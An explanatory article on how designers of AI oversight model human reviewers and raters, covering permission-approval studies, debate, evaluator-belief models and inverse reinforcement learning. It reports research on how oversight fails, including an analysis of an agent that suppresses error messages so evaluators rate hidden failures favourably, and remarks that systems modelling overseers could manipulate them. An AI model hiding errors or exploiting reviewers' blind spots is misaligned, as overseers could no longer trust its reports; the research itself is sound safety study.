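# Models of Human and Organisational Behaviour in the Design of AI Oversight

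## What is being modelled, and what makes a model of people valid

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and correct, stop or retrain it when it goes wrong. Designers of oversight have to make assumptions about how often these people misjudge, how long they stay attentive, how much they can understand in the time they have, and what their organisation does with a warning. A human model is any explicit description of how people choose, judge or act, or a predictor that a computer learns from data about them. Some human models are equations with estimated parameters. Many designers never write down their assumptions, which then show only in the design itself, for instance in a rule that a person must approve every risky step.

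AI coding agents work under such a rule. They are programs built on language models that write software and also run commands, read files and install packages on the developer's computer. Midway through a task, the agent stops, displays a command and asks for permission, and the developer approves or rejects it. This makes people safer only if the developer reads the request, can tell from its text what the command will do, is about as careful with the sixtieth request as with the first, and is willing to refuse and lose some time.

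There is some evidence of how far these assumptions hold. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, since most requests are probably harmless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing at the time for replacing these requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to welcome a low refusal rate.

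Even users who read a request may not be able to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files partly to problems with the user's review. In 80 of them, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains.

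Developers who review one kind of output carefully may approve another without a close look, and a human model that gives each person a single level of diligence will miss this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this, as users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests.

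### What counts as oversight

In 2025 a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to settle what human oversight should mean. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as work that people deliberately take on to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to a sufficiently low level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, however many approvals are on record.

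The framework separates a task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, where overseers watch that work and act on it. One person can have a role in both, as the developer with the coding agent does. Oversight also happens on several timescales. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report in real time. A designer notices the system's accuracy drifting over many cases and retrains it, which acts on the system as a whole. A compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. People who rate an AI system's outputs during training are overseers too, because the definition includes retraining as an intervention.

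Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for both monitoring and intervening. To monitor, overseers need the relevant information, have to notice it, and have to interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action has to be available that addresses the risk without unacceptable downsides. The developer at the keyboard has full authority to refuse a command and can do so with one keystroke, so the difficulty in that case is mostly with monitoring. In other cases the difficulty can be with intervening, and Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

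### Teaching a system from human judgement

Much oversight takes place before a system reaches any user. In training from human feedback, people rate an AI system's outputs, often by saying which of two is better. Developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the AI system so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. This way, developers don't have to write down a full set of rules for good behaviour, which nobody knows how to do. However, the system learns to produce what people approve of, including outputs they approve of by mistake.

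In an early case, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but on the screen this looked like a grasp, so they approved, and their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. More evaluators watching the same video would have been liable to make the same mistake. Averaging more judgements does not remove this kind of error because it is systematic, which means it is in the same direction each time.

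The difficulty grows with the system's ability. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gives the example of raters who have to judge code but cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge work they could not check unaided, typically by reducing a hard question to easier ones.

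Debate is one such method. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the Alaska debater has no reply and loses. The judge only has to follow the exchange, not think of the passport problem unaided. If both debaters are skilled enough to foresee which arguments would fail, a single exchange is also evidence about all the others they might have had.

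The hope is that the most convincing strategy in this game is also the truthful one. Irving and Askell thought this depended on the judge. Judges who can follow an argument and drop a bias once it is pointed out would reach answers they could not reach alone, but judges who cling to the bias would train the debaters to exploit it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but called this only an intuition. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a newer objection about what happens after a single debate is judged. It considers AI systems that do safety research, much of which consists of loosely defined tasks where human approval does not indicate correctness. Debate may not be enough there, according to the paper, because nobody has a good way to combine many pieces of correlated evidence.

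### Three uses of a human model

A human model can help to correct the signal on which developers train an AI system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work this out for cases like the robot hand. They describe a piece of behaviour ξ by the strength of its features, λ(ξ), and give each feature a weight R for how much the evaluator likes it. The behaviour's true value is the weighted sum

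G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ) · R.

The evaluator, however, sees only an observation o and forms a belief ε(o) about the features, so that the feedback is

G(o) = Σ ε(o) · R.

Suppose there is a single feature, "the ball is grasped". Its true value is λ = 0, but the evaluator believes ε = 1 and gives feedback of 1. Ordinary training assigns that 1 to the actual behaviour, which is a hand hovering in front of the ball. A designer who knows what the evaluator believed can solve 1 = 1 · R to get R = 1, and conclude that grasping is worth 1 and the actual behaviour is worth 0.

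The correction depends on how accurate the assumed belief is. If the evaluator saw that the hand was hovering and wanted to encourage the approach, the correction discards sound feedback. Also, when the evaluator's beliefs vary too little between observations, many different weights fit the same feedback. Lang and Forré prove under what conditions this ambiguity disappears. They also concede that nobody can model an evaluator's beliefs exactly, and they look for looser models that would still work. Their work is theoretical and includes no trial with evaluators.

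Other human models serve to predict where supervision will fail. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, considers a guard program that decides which of a coding agent's actions go to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them by the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan ran this reviewer on 125 hand-labelled actions, weighted towards hard cases. When the guard sent everything to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent 64% of actions, the best setting for that capacity, 42% did. More review made the simulated arrangement less safe. But that result follows from the shape of the curve, which Turan assumed and did not fit to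 any real reviewer, as the paper itself points out.

In the same paper, a model of people stands in for real reviewers. To find out whether reviewers agree on what is risky, Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. The pragmatic role marked 87 actions as safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Simulated participants cost little, but it is not known whether three human reviewers would have disagreed as much, or over the same actions. Turan presents the roles as a proxy.

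These uses require different kinds of accuracy. A designer who wants to correct feedback needs to know what a particular evaluator believed about a particular output. Someone who sets a reviewer's workload can use an average failure rate, provided that the model correctly predicts how the rate changes with workload. A model that stands in for people has to reproduce the spread of their answers, including their disagreements. A model's success in one use is therefore only weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

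### The designer's model and the system's model

Each model above is a designer's model, meaning one held by the people who build the oversight. An AI system can also contain its own model of people, a system's model, which arises in training without anyone writing it. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that language models hold beliefs about the person they are talking to, and stress that these beliefs may not match the actual person.

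In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The probes they applied after asking the model about its user were 94% to 98% accurate, which they took as a sign that the model builds a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the user's words, with no language model involved, reached 91% to 98%, so the probes may simply have picked up cues in the wording. The earlier accuracies therefore cannot establish that the model has a picture of its user, though it may still have one.

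The consequences of a model's errors and successes depend on who holds it. Engineers can read, test and revise a designer's model, and if it is wrong, the oversight has a gap. A system's model is hard to inspect, and a system that predicts more accurately what its overseer wants and notices can serve that person better or manipulate them better. A designer's model can also be built from a system's model. Lang and Forré suggest modelling an evaluator's beliefs by adapting the internal representations of a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose AI model. The designer's model could then inherit whatever the foundation model gets wrong about people.

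### How the human side became a research field

In 2019, Irving and Askell started from the premise that if people answered every question about their values reliably and accurately, the only uncertainties left would be in the machine learning. People do not, so someone has to find out how they do answer, and Irving and Askell called on social scientists to help. They also thought this research should not wait for better AI. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so they proposed replacing the AI debaters with two people, one of them lying, who argue before a human judge who knows less than either.

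In informal trials, people played the debaters. In one game, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and a single pixel that each could reveal at the end. The honest debater usually won by getting the liar to commit to claims about ever smaller regions of the picture. But people find it hard to lie fluently at speed, and an AI system might not, so a judge could spoil the game by demanding fifteen seconds of rapid detail. When experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Letting the judge ask questions fixed this in the next attempt. Language models can now argue in prose, which largely removes the original reason for using people as debaters, but how good the judges are is still an open question.

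In 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a fund with grants of up to £1 million for researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science. UK AISI received more than 800 applications in the first round and chose 60 projects. The problem in its cognitive science agenda is to design a rating procedure that still yields a model with good outputs when the raters are biased, have limited attention and know less than the model. Candidate procedures include weighting ratings by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters, letting them discuss first, and giving them AI assistants, though raters might ignore the assistants or follow them uncritically. The agenda assumes that each output has a quality which is knowable in principle. This assumption makes experiments possible but leaves out cases where people disagree about what "good" means.

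Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper with Irving among its authors, bring those cases back in. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- judgement that is biased and shifts with the context
- values that differ from person to person and stay in dispute
- limits on how long people can attend and how much they can get through
- weak counterfactual reasoning, that is, difficulty in working out what would have happened otherwise
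- expertise-limited verification, where the overseer does not know enough to check the work

The developer with the coding agent runs into at least the third and fifth bottlenecks. The list is a research programme and does not rank the bottlenecks by the harm they cause. It also describes the people making judgements more fully than their workplaces. Gaube and colleagues add organisational factors, such as productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. A model of the individual reviewer would leave out that pressure.

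### Construct, external and predictive validity

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to measure. An approval rate, for example, measures trust in a coding agent only if people approve actions because they have judged them to be sound. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests, tiring over time, and skipping the review when a deadline was close. A company that took their approvals as a sign of growing trust and loosened the agent's permissions would be responding to fatigue. Human ratings used in training raise the same doubt. What human feedback signals actually measure is one of the four guiding questions in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues.

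External validity concerns whether a finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. Anthropic's testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so their 13.6% may not carry over to an engineer guarding a real production database. The engineer's figure could be higher or lower, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose, which can make people careless, but knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Irving and Askell raised the same issue for debate when they asked whether a person who judges well in one domain judges well in another. Debate depends on this transfer because its purpose is to settle questions that have no answer key.

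A model has predictive validity if it forecasts behaviour that was not used to build it. Turan's fatigue curve appeared in June 2026 and Anthropic's figures in August, so the figures can serve as a rough test of the curve, although the commands and conditions differed. The curve correctly predicted that reviewers would get worse as requests piled up, but it overestimated their performance. It starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, whereas the testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands at first and about 5% later. Turan had warned that real reviewers err even when fresh, but the size of the gap changes the practical advice. If reviewers miss more than four in five dangerous commands from the start, adjusting how many requests reach them can recover very little.

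## Inferring what people want from what they choose

A fatigue curve like Turan's predicts how often people will make mistakes on a task that has a right answer. Developers who train an AI system from human feedback have to work in the other direction, inferring what people value from the outputs they chose, mistakes included. To do this, they need a model of how people's values affect their choices.

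The usual one is the noisy-rationality model, also known as the Boltzmann model after a formula of the same shape in physics. It assumes that people tend to choose the better option, and that they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(β × value),

where β measures how consistently a person picks what they value more. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at a very high β the better option wins almost every time. Suppose two answers have values of 2 and 1, and β is 1. A rater then chooses the better answer with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. With β = 3 the probability is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³), or 95%.

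Developers use the formula in reverse, observing how often people choose each option and solving for the values. But they can infer only from a choice rate of 73% that β times the gap in value equals 1. The gap could be 1 with β = 1, or one third with β = 3, so they can't distinguish a careless rater with a strong preference from a careful rater with a weak one.

This does little harm with a single rater, because multiplying all of someone's values by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. It matters more when developers pool several raters' choices. If a careless rater picks answer A 73% of the time and a careful rater picks answer B 73% of the time, the data look like a tie, even though the careless rater may care three times as much about the outcome.

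Mistakes in people's choices can also help show how much better one option is than another. Someone who never errs picks the better option every time, whether the gap in value is 1 or 0.1, so their choices reveal the order of the options but not the distance between them. A rater with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 52% of the time when it is 0.1. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that irrationality can help in working out what people value, provided that the model of the irrationality is correct.

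The Boltzmann model is wrong when errors are systematic. If an optical illusion leads evaluators to prefer the worse of two videos 73% of the time, the formula returns a gap of 1 in favour of the worse video. Experiments on human judges are needed to measure how large such biases are in practice.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system seeing only people's actions cannot learn both their values and their errors without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all of the person's biases.

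A developer who approves every command that a coding agent proposes may want the commands to run and act sensibly on that wish. The developer may instead want them not to run but reliably do the opposite of what would serve that wish, or may want nothing in particular and approve by reflex. All three accounts predict the same approvals. The Boltzmann formula has the same problem if β can be negative, because a gap of −1 with β = −1 gives the same 73% probability as a gap of 1 with β = 1.

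More observation does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the system knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, for any set of values, some planner turns those values into the observed behaviour. A system that acts on its best guess therefore takes a large risk, because whatever it does, under some values that fit the evidence its loss is at least half that of the worst possible mistake.

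Choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as a scientist usually would, cannot distinguish what people want from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the values. In any account that fits, running the planner on the values produces the person's behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into an empty account, such as "this person does these things whatever they value" or "this person values doing exactly these things". The empty accounts are therefore never much longer than the shortest account there is. Reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

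Whether "never much longer" holds depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true account takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable. This seems fair, though it rests on intuition, because nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also conjecture that the true account is longer than the empty ones. It would have to state the size of every bias in every setting. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Even if the conjecture were false, the true account would only be as short as the empty ones, so choosing the simplest account would still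 not identify it.

No developer starts by treating every conceivable planner as a candidate, which is the premise that matters most in practice. For example, requiring β to be positive rules out a person who always acts against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and call such requirements normative assumptions because observation alone cannot justify them. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. They mention one promising method in which a learned planner starts as noisily rational and then adapts to the systematic errors in the data.

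Another reply is to collect other kinds of evidence, for instance by asking people what they want. This helps, but speaking is also behaviour, so the system has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is mild but not always safe, because the order of questions in a survey can change the values people report, and people have blind spots about their own biases. The argument therefore shows that some of the answer always comes from the designer, who may be wrong, but not that learning from people is hopeless.

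### How wrong a choice model can be

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a person's values from a series of actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far people can depart from the field's three standard models of behaviour before the inferred values are wrong. The first model assumes that people always act optimally, the second is the Boltzmann model, and the third, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people weigh reward against keeping their behaviour varied. The proofs assume unlimited data, so the errors they describe come from the models themselves.

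| Assumed model | Can it still identify the best behaviour? | Can it still rank all behaviour correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Not if the model is wrong in any way | No, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | Yes, if people take the best actions most often | Only if nothing but β is wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple condition known | Only if nothing but the weight on variety is wrong |

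The Boltzmann model does best. It can identify the best behaviour without an exact description of people's mistakes, as long as people take every action some of the time and the best actions most often. A tired reviewer's occasional slips would usually meet this condition, but a bias that makes a worse action the most common one would not. Recovering the full ranking of behaviours requires much more, and the ranking matters whenever a system cannot achieve the best behaviour and has to choose among worse ones.

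All three models also require assumptions about how people weigh the future against the present, which economists call the discount rate, and about how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate proved that an error in either assumption removes the guarantee of finding the best behaviour, but they then presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct values. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error in the inferred values on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the values rank all behaviour correctly. They found that even the smallest error in the discount rate rules out any guarantee of staying below 0.5, which is a very large error.

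The reason is that many different reward functions explain the same behaviour. Let Φ be any number attached to each situation, and γ the weight on the next step relative to the present one. Adding

γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

to every reward leaves a person's behaviour unchanged, because what the person gains on entering a situation is cancelled on leaving it. But this works only for the correct γ. Suppose the system assumes γ = 0.99 when the truth is 0.98. Each step then leaves an uncancelled reward of 0.01 × Φ(next situation). If Φ is 1,000 for some situation, the system could credit the person with a reward of 10 for entering it, although the person does not care about it at all. Since Φ can be as large as one likes, a smaller error in γ does not limit the damage.

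*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) predicts the same weakness in most models of behaviour. However, these results describe the worst case. They prove that large errors are possible, but not that they are common. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, a system might avoid the problem by considering only a narrow range of plausible reward functions. This works only if the true reward function is in that range. The result about discount rates matters mainly for systems that learn by watching people act over time, because a rater who compares two finished answers isn't revealing a plan.

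Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so some error is almost certain. Skalse and Abate recommend that developers examine the learned reward function before relying on it, combine it with other data, and use training methods that allow for errors in it.

### Raters who misjudge the system or see only part of its work

Even a developer who knows β has to decide what "value" means in the Boltzmann formula. One common version adds up the rewards in the clip the rater watches. Another measures how good the actions are if the system acts perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues propose a version in which the rater judges the actions based on their beliefs about what the system can do.

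Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who expects flawless driving prefers the cliff road. If the trained car drives imperfectly, this preference can send it over the edge. A rater who underestimates the car teaches it to take needless detours. Ideally, a rater would accurately predict how well the system will perform after training, though they treat this as a theoretical reference point and do not propose to calculate it.

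In a study with human participants, priming them with different beliefs about a system's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. In simulations, raters who assumed a perfect system often produced worse results than those with more realistic expectations. This is useful because telling raters what a system can and cannot do is easier than modelling their wrong assumptions.

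A rater may also lack information about what the system has done. AI agents now carry out long tasks on computers, and users see only a log or a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an agent that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The agent can add an instruction to its command that hides error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the evaluator sees the same log as if the agent had installed the driver and never tried to install CUDA.

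The table below works through one version of this example. The evaluator would object to a hidden error, for which the agent loses 1 point, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure has been hidden when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

| What the agent did after installing the driver | True value | Evaluator's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Installed CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| Stopped | 1 | −2 |
| Failed to install CUDA and showed the error | −4 | −4 |
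| Failed to install CUDA and hid the error | −5 | −2 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome, but it gets a better rating than the visible one. Its rating of −2 is the average of 1 and −5, the values of the two possibilities that the evaluator considers equally likely. If the installation succeeds half the time, an agent that shows its errors is worth 3.5 on average and also gets an average rating of 3.5. An agent that suppresses them is worth only 3 but gets 4.5, so training favours suppression. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as the ratings depend on how outcomes look to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation.

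More suspicious evaluators would solve the problem in this case, but only if they were more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Suspicion can also make training favour the worse choice. Suppose that the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver, and that the evaluator is 90% sure that silence hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1 but gets a rating of −4.4. Attempting the installation with all errors visible is worth −2.5 on average and gets an average rating of −2.5, so training favours the attempt. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value to look better. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work was done and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

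They prove that at least one of these two failures is present whenever ordinary training on such ratings settles on behaviour that is worse than the best available, and the best behaviour does not get the top rating. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and that evaluators follow the Boltzmann formula given what they believe. The second assumption is generous, and real evaluators could make matters worse.

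If developers know what the evaluator believes, they can build those beliefs into the training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases with an artificial evaluator. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of them. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the remaining case, the agent still learned to suppress errors. The evaluator can't tell a successful installation with error messages switched off from one with them left on, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of installation. If the evaluator thinks both are equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other changes no rating. An agent that learns the wrong pair of values will suppress errors, even though its model of the evaluator is correct.

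Where no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is much more encouraging than the result about discount rates, and it means that an approximate model of beliefs could be worth having. Developers can also avoid modelling beliefs by combining a few expensive ratings based on everything the agent did with many cheap ratings based on the log. Alternatively, they can let evaluators question the agent about what the evaluators didn't see, which requires a way of getting honest answers.

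The system inferring the preferences can also lack information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a system that can observe a user's text and clicks but not their goals or interpretations. A reward model that uses only the current message cannot distinguish between two users who type the same words for different reasons, but estimating each user's hidden state from the conversation so far sometimes makes this possible.

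### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and Forré model an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the ball is grasped. This is more realistic than the model behind the CUDA example, in which the evaluator assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. They mainly ask when ratings, combined with a model of the evaluator's beliefs, are enough to determine what the evaluator values.

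A belief model is complete if any two sets of feature weights that would produce the same ratings also assign the same value to everything the system could do. The ratings then determine the value of every possible behaviour, even when several sets of weights fit them. One sufficient condition is that the true features of every possible behaviour are weighted sums of the features the evaluator believed they saw in the examples.

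In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates four blocks of code based on four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. Its true features are (1, 0, 0, 1), but the evaluator believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). The evaluator sees no vulnerability in the other three blocks either. The weight on vulnerabilities is therefore multiplied by zero in every rating, so any value of that weight would fit the ratings, including one that makes the reward function favour insecure code.

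The designer can correct this mistake if the evaluator also rates a block with the same true features and notices its vulnerability. For example, the evaluator might give this block −4 and the block with the missed vulnerability 1. The rating of 1 implies that validity is worth 1, and the rating of −4 then implies that a vulnerability is worth −5. With these weights, the designer can work out that the block rated 1 is really worth −4. This works even if the evaluator misjudges some blocks, as long as it notices this kind of fault at least once.

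Prior knowledge can replace some of the ratings. In another example, a child rates stories, but the ratings don't separately show how much the child likes scary ones. If the designer already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, the designer can work out the weight on one from the weight on the other. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, this only helps if the prior knowledge is correct.

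The code example also shows how demanding the approach is. Evaluators must recognise at least some instances of every kind of fault that matters, but an advanced system might produce faults that no evaluator ever recognises. The designer must also know about the vulnerability that the evaluator missed.

Exact belief models are also unattainable because nobody has a list of the features a person uses to judge. Lang and Forré instead look for a looser model that must cover the exact one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of ratings and true values the exact model allows. If the covering model is complete, it leads to the right values even though nobody knows the exact model. But a looser model can leave more ambiguity, so it is less likely to be complete.

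One proposal is to build a covering model from the internal activity of a foundation model instead of a list of features. One version of the foundation model reads everything the AI system did. A second version reads only what the evaluator saw and, ideally, understands it only as well as the evaluator does. Developers fit weights so that the second version's activity predicts the evaluator's ratings. They then apply the same weights to the first version's activity to score what the system actually did.

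This is simplest when the evaluator's only problem is missing information, as with the installation log. The same foundation model can then fill both roles, as long as developers give it no more information than the evaluator had while they fit the weights. In ordinary training, the reward model may receive the full record while the evaluator sees only an excerpt, so it learns to associate the evaluator's approval with events the evaluator did not know about.

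It is harder when evaluators see everything but do not understand it, as with the missed vulnerability. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the foundation model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and the evidence they cite is mixed. A model trained to predict how people behave in experiments developed internal activity that could predict the brain activity of people doing the same task, so a model that imitates people may resemble them internally as well as in its output. But other studies found that a model's internal activity can indicate whether a statement is true even when its output is false. A foundation model imitating a careless evaluator may therefore still represent the vulnerability internally, and the fitted weights would then treat the insecurity of the code as a reason for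 the evaluator's approval.

Lang and Forré also describe how to test the proposal. Researchers could start with artificial evaluators whose beliefs they know, and compare the method with ordinary training while varying how much the evaluator sees. They could also use sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into readable features, to check whether a fault the evaluator missed is also absent from the limited version.

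## Systematic errors in human judges

Nobody has a list of the mistakes that human judges make, whereas such lists exist for artificial evaluators. The harm these mistakes do depends largely on whether different judges make the same ones.

Suppose several people score an answer out of 10. Each score is the answer's true quality, plus a bias b that all the raters share, plus a personal error that averages out to zero, has a standard deviation of σ and is independent of everyone else's. The expected squared error of the average of n scores is then

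b² + σ²/n.

Suppose an answer deserves a 5 but reads so fluently that people give it a 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The expected squared error is 1 + 4 = 5 for one rater and 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 for the average of 100. Averaging removes almost all of the random error but none of the bias, so the average score will be close to 6 instead of 5.

A majority vote between two answers can be less accurate than a single rater. If seven raters each have an independent 70% chance of picking the better answer, the majority is right 87% of the time. On a question where a misleading detail lowers each rater's chance to 30%, the majority is right only 13% of the time. Raters' average accuracy isn't enough to tell a designer whether voting will help. Raters who average 70% may have a 70% chance on every question, in which case voting helps a great deal. But they may instead all be right on the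 same 70% of questions and all wrong on the rest, in which case the majority is right 70% of the time no matter how many of them vote.

### Confidence, crowds and discussion

A designer can also weight each vote by the rater's confidence. If two raters each choose A with a confidence of 40 out of 100 and a third chooses B with 90, B wins by 90 to 80. This helps if people are more often right when they feel sure, but it makes the result less accurate on questions where the wrong answer is the convincing one.

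Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested several of these methods with 507 non-experts. Each person first chose between two statements about a scientific or technical development, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only supported research into them. Most then read a debate about the statements between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

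Judges were more often right when they were confident. After the debate, 61% of all judgements were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 improved accuracy by only one more point and left 28% of the judgements. A developer who trained only on confident ratings would have more accurate data but far less of it.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from reading the debate, and voting added little. Carro and colleagues regrouped the answers into votes and found that the majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Weighting by confidence gave 46% and 65%. Single judges reached 61% after the debate. Three judges of that accuracy with fully independent errors would reach about 66% by simple majority. Shared errors may have lowered the accuracy of the real votes, though the sample is too small to be sure.

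Discussion did not make judges more accurate. Judges who talked in groups of two to four were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it. By contrast, Navajas and colleagues (2018), whose work UK AISI cites in its agenda, found that pooling the conclusions of a few small discussions was more accurate than the average of a large crowd. The tasks may explain the difference. People who estimate a quantity can each bring a different piece of knowledge, whereas the judges knew little about the subject and had mostly read the same debate.

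The same study showed the effect of shared errors more clearly in panels of AI judges. When all the judges were copies of one model and the researchers instructed most of them to hold a false belief, voting preserved the majority's mistake, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't help significantly. In discussions among three copies, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but these judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

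Errors that all reviewers share become more serious once a developer trains a system on the reviewers' approval. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that such training concentrates the system's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A blind spot that rarely mattered in ordinary work can then account for most of the mistakes that reviewers miss.

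### Assuming only that errors are rare

Designers can't correct judges' systematic errors without knowing where they occur. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) asks whether a debate could still be safe if designers assumed only that there aren't too many of these errors.

He treats the human judge as a random function from questions to answers, H: X → ΔY. For each question in X, H gives a probability for every answer in Y. For example, when asked whether a piece of code deletes files, the judge might say "no" 80% of the time. A debate is a shortcut through a much larger computation that splits a hard question into smaller ones until people can answer them directly. There are too many of these smaller questions to ask a person all of them, so the debaters' disagreement determines which ones the judge has to settle.

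If H is systematically wrong about a question, asking again doesn't help, so the computation has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

The protocol has two debaters. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also gets to choose a rule R that marks some questions, as long as

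Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε for x drawn from μ.

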